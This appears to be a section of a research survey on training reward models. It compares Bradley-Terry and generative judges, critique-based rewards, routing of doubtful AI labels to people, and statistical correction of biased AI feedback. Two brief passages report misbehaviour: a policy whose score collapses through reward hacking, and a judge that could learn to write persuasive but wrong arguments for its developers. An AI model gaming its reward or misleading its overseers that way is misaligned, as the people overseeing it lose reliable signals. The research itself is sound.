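Training data may matter more than a reward model's format. Liu and colleagues trained plain Bradley-Terry models on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked together. Their eight-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge content despite differences in style. The best generative reward model in their comparison had 32 billion parameters and scored 83.9%. The generative models hadn't been trained on the same data, so the result doesn't show which format would score higher if they had.

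A judge can also learn to pick the right winner for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics, but with only two options it leads to the right one half the time by luck, so training that rewards correct verdicts also rewards a lot of bad reasoning.

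Their remedy is to have human labellers write critiques as well as pick a winner. The judge model gets a reward of 0 for picking the wrong winner, and 1 for picking the right one plus a bonus if the main points of its critique match the human one. This improved accuracy on held-out human preferences for both models they tried. Because written critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs that have only a label, and report results comparable to having human critiques for every pair. GPT-5 mini decided whether critiques matched, and its decisions agreed with the researchers' own on 42 of 49 examples.

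In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether more accurate judges train better policies. They used creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned and some of which only named a winner. Each judge was used to train policies by choosing between two new stories at a time, and the large evaluator rated the policies.

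The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the judges that only named a winner produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy each had four billion parameters, the policy trained with the winner-only judge peaked at 961 Elo points, and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. The second policy then showed the pattern of reward hacking, falling to 501 by the end of the main run, below the 542 of a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge.

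The comparison is biased toward the non-reasoning judges, because the large evaluator also picked winners without reasoning and was trained the same way, so it may share their blind spots. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Still, the fall from 803 to 501 happened within a single training run, so accuracy on fixed pairs didn't prevent that policy from getting worse. Judges larger than the policy continued to help, especially those that didn't reason.

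### Sending doubtful pairs to people

It is cheaper to collect human labels only where the AI label is likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label every pair, trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on those labels, and then uses the reward model to identify which pairs need human labels.

For each training pair, the program subtracts the score of the labelled loser from the score of the labelled winner. A large positive margin means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. A margin near zero means that the reward model found no clear reason for the label, and a negative one means that the label contradicts what it learned elsewhere. The program sorts the pairs by margin and handles them differently:

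- It keeps the AI label where the margin is large and positive.
- It reverses the label, without asking anyone, where the margin is strongly negative.
- It sends people pairs from the low end of the remaining range, starting next to the ones it reversed.

The next reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and on the human labels, each repeated four times so that the AI labels don't swamp them. Many doubtful AI labels stay out of the training set. The cycle then repeats, with people labelling 4% of the working set each round. Xu and colleagues worked on a quarter of the data, so people labelled 1% of the full dataset each round. The last reward model labelled everything else. The robot experiments with LIV had a similar design, with people labelling some of the pairs that the reward model was uncertain about.

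On Anthropic's dialogues, routing 6% of the pairs to human annotators raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's summaries, routing 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Human labels for the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy far less. Per human label, routing added about 16 times as much accuracy as random selection on the dialogues and five times as much on the summaries.

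Choosing the right pairs explains only part of this. In another test with GPT-4o mini as the labeller, Xu and colleagues kept the routing but didn't repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful AI ones. Accuracy on dialogue rose from 75.0% to 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few thousand human labels can't correct for a much larger number of wrong AI labels on similar pairs. This may also be why Google saw no gain from pooling.

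The researchers also trained chat models on each set of labels with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare these models' answers with the starting model's.

| Labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
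| GPT-4o plus routed human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Xu and colleagues considered the original human labels too noisy to serve as ground truth, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The experiment uses these cleaned labels as its "human" labels, so the accuracy figures partly measure how well one reward model can predict another.

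With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of 1.5 points. The original human labels did not clearly beat GPT-4o's on either task. On dialogue, cleaning the human labels with a reward model accounts for 4.7 of the 6.5 points between the cleaned labels and GPT-4o's, so most of the gap that routing closed came from the cleaning. Routing also beat the cleaned labels by about two points on each task, which is about as large a difference as chance could plausibly produce.

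### Which pairs need a person?

A reward margin picks out individual pairs but doesn't indicate their subject. Benchmark results from Liu and colleagues give some indirect evidence about which kinds of prompt need human labels.

For questions with a right answer, the better judge depends on the subject. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the Skywork model trained on jointly checked labels scored 76.6% on knowledge, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 67.5% at its highest setting. But o3-mini scored 89.8% on logical reasoning, compared with 75.5% for Skywork, and 100% on coding. Human labels are probably wasted on code that a reasoning model can check or a computer can run.

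Liu and colleagues also used human labels to guide the AI labeller rather than replace it. Over eight rounds, they tested their reward model on pairs that people had labelled carefully. Where the model was wrong or unsure, they retrieved similar unlabelled pairs, up to eight for each mistake. Language models then labelled these pairs, with the most similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The final reward model scored 0.9 points higher than one trained on language-model labels made without the examples. Each human label could thus improve many AI labels, though direct human checking helped more.

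### Subtracting the average error

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects the total effect of the AI labels on training, instead of correcting individual pairs as routing does. Its method is closely related to prediction-powered inference, a 2023 statistical technique that combines a few measurements with many predictions.

Suppose an AI labeller compares 10,000 pairs, each with a faithful summary and a vivid but misleading one, and chooses the faithful summary 55% of the time. The AI and people both label another 500 pairs, drawn at random. On these, the AI chooses the faithful summary 53% of the time and people choose it 67% of the time. The AI's rate is 14 points lower, so the corrected estimate for the large set is $55 + 14 = 69\%$. The best-fitting reward gap rises from 0.20 to 0.80.

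The human labels alone would have given 67%. The corrected figure is higher because the AI chose the faithful summaries less often in the small sample than in the large one, which suggests that the small sample, by chance, slightly understated how often faithful summaries are preferred.

The training loss applies the same subtraction. For $N$ pairs with only AI labels $\hat z$ and $n$ pairs that also have human labels $z$, it is

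$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI}} \ell(\pi;\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_i) - \ell(\pi; z_i)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair and $w_i$ is a weight. The bracket is simpler than it looks. If $h$ is the policy's implicit reward gap between the two answers, then $-\log\sigma(-h) + \log\sigma(h) = h$, so the bracket equals $(z_i - \hat z_i)\,h$. It is zero when the person and the AI agree. When they disagree, it pushes the gap towards the person's choice with constant force. On average, the gradient becomes $\sigma(h) - z$, exactly what human labels would have given.

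Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the policy less as it comes to agree with a label, but this correction pushes with constant force. A policy large enough to memorise each disputed pair could therefore lower the loss without limit. The theory avoids this problem by assuming bounded rewards and a policy class of limited complexity.

The weight $w_i$ is needed when the human-labelled answers come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the probability that the AI-data model would write the two answers, divided by the probability that the human-data model would. For long texts this ratio can vary greatly, so a few pairs can dominate the correction. If two answers have 200 tokens each and every token is 1% more likely under the AI-data model, the weight is $1.01^{400}$, or about 54. The weight is 1 if people label a random part of the same data.

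Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The bound holds if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent the true reward, and the two sources of answers overlap. The part of the bound due to human labels grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% therefore reduces the number of human labels needed to about a quarter.

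### How much do the AI labels add?

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues took a labelled dataset, reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI labeller, and restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. The last row of the table instead uses two real models, with Qwen3 1.7B as the AI labeller and Qwen3 30B standing in for the human. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

| Task | Starting model | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on all true labels |
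|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, two real labellers | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These are win rates against reference answers, judged by another language model. The correction closed most of the gap in every case. But none of the experiments trained a policy on the 20% of true labels alone, and that policy might have done about as well.

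With 40% of labels reversed, identifying the better of two closely matched responses takes $1/0.2^2 = 25$ times as many labels as with clean ones. The noisy 80% of the dataset therefore holds about as much information as clean labels for 3.2% of it, while the other 20% is clean. Very noisy AI labels can also make the estimate worse in the example with 500 human labels, where the human labels alone give 67% with a standard error of 2.1 points. If the AI disagrees with people on 18% of pairs, the correction reduces the error to 1.9 points, as if people had labelled about 640 pairs. If the AI's labels are 40% random reversals, the corrected estimate has an error of 2.8 points, which is larger than with human labels alone, so the developer would do better to discard the AI labels.

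Random reversals are also a poor imitation of the consistent biases that the method is meant to fix.

A second version of the method directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, without relying on Bradley-Terry. It again subtracts the AI's average error. In its most realistic test, on summaries, both labellers were models, with one standing in for people. They agreed on 78% of pairs, about as often as Google's labeller agreed with people. The correction raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%. Giving extra weight to the stand-in's labels raised it to 82.4%, close to the 84.3% from using such labels throughout. Xia and colleagues prove that this version beats human labels alone in large samples, but the proof requires the AI's preference probabilities to approach people's.

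The correction needs a random sample of human labels, so it can't simply reuse the labels from routing, which come from the pairs where the AI is most likely to be wrong. If the AI's figure were 30 points below the human figure on 500 such pairs, the corrected estimate in the example would be 85% instead of 69%.

### When people are the wrong standard

Each method treats a disagreement between a person and the AI as the AI's mistake. Suppose an AI labeller chooses the faithful summary 80% of the time, while hurried raters choose it only 60% of the time because they are drawn to the vivid one. Statistical correction would treat the 20-point difference as bias in the AI's labels and remove it. A judge trained on the raters' choices would learn to write arguments for the vivid summary, which might persuade a developer who checks the judge's reasoning.

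Routing is the method most exposed to human error, because it sends people the hardest pairs and then repeats their answers four times. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong human labels get mixed up with hard pairs and spread through later rounds, so they cleaned the labels first. Their cleaning assumes that a reward model can detect wrong human labels, and if it can, human judgment is no longer the standard for which labels are correct.

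Statistical correction handles occasional slips better, but they still bias its results. If 20% of the human labels are careless reversals, a true preference of 69% appears as 61%, and the method corrects towards 61%. The usual theory treats each human label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls this assumption idealised and studies how to check whether annotators satisfy it and how to motivate them to do so.

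Giving annotators more help can improve the human labels used as the standard. Liu and colleagues' annotators produced more useful labels when they had a language model's notes on what a good answer needed, and better ones still when they had search engines and AI assistants. For a fixed number of human labels, this help may matter more than the method for combining them with AI labels.

Shen, Yao and colleagues prove in *MiCRo* that when a population contains groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that more data can't remove. Correcting every label wouldn't remove it either, because the model would still score responses the same way for every user. Serving each group requires knowing which group a user belongs to, and ordinary preference labels don't record that.
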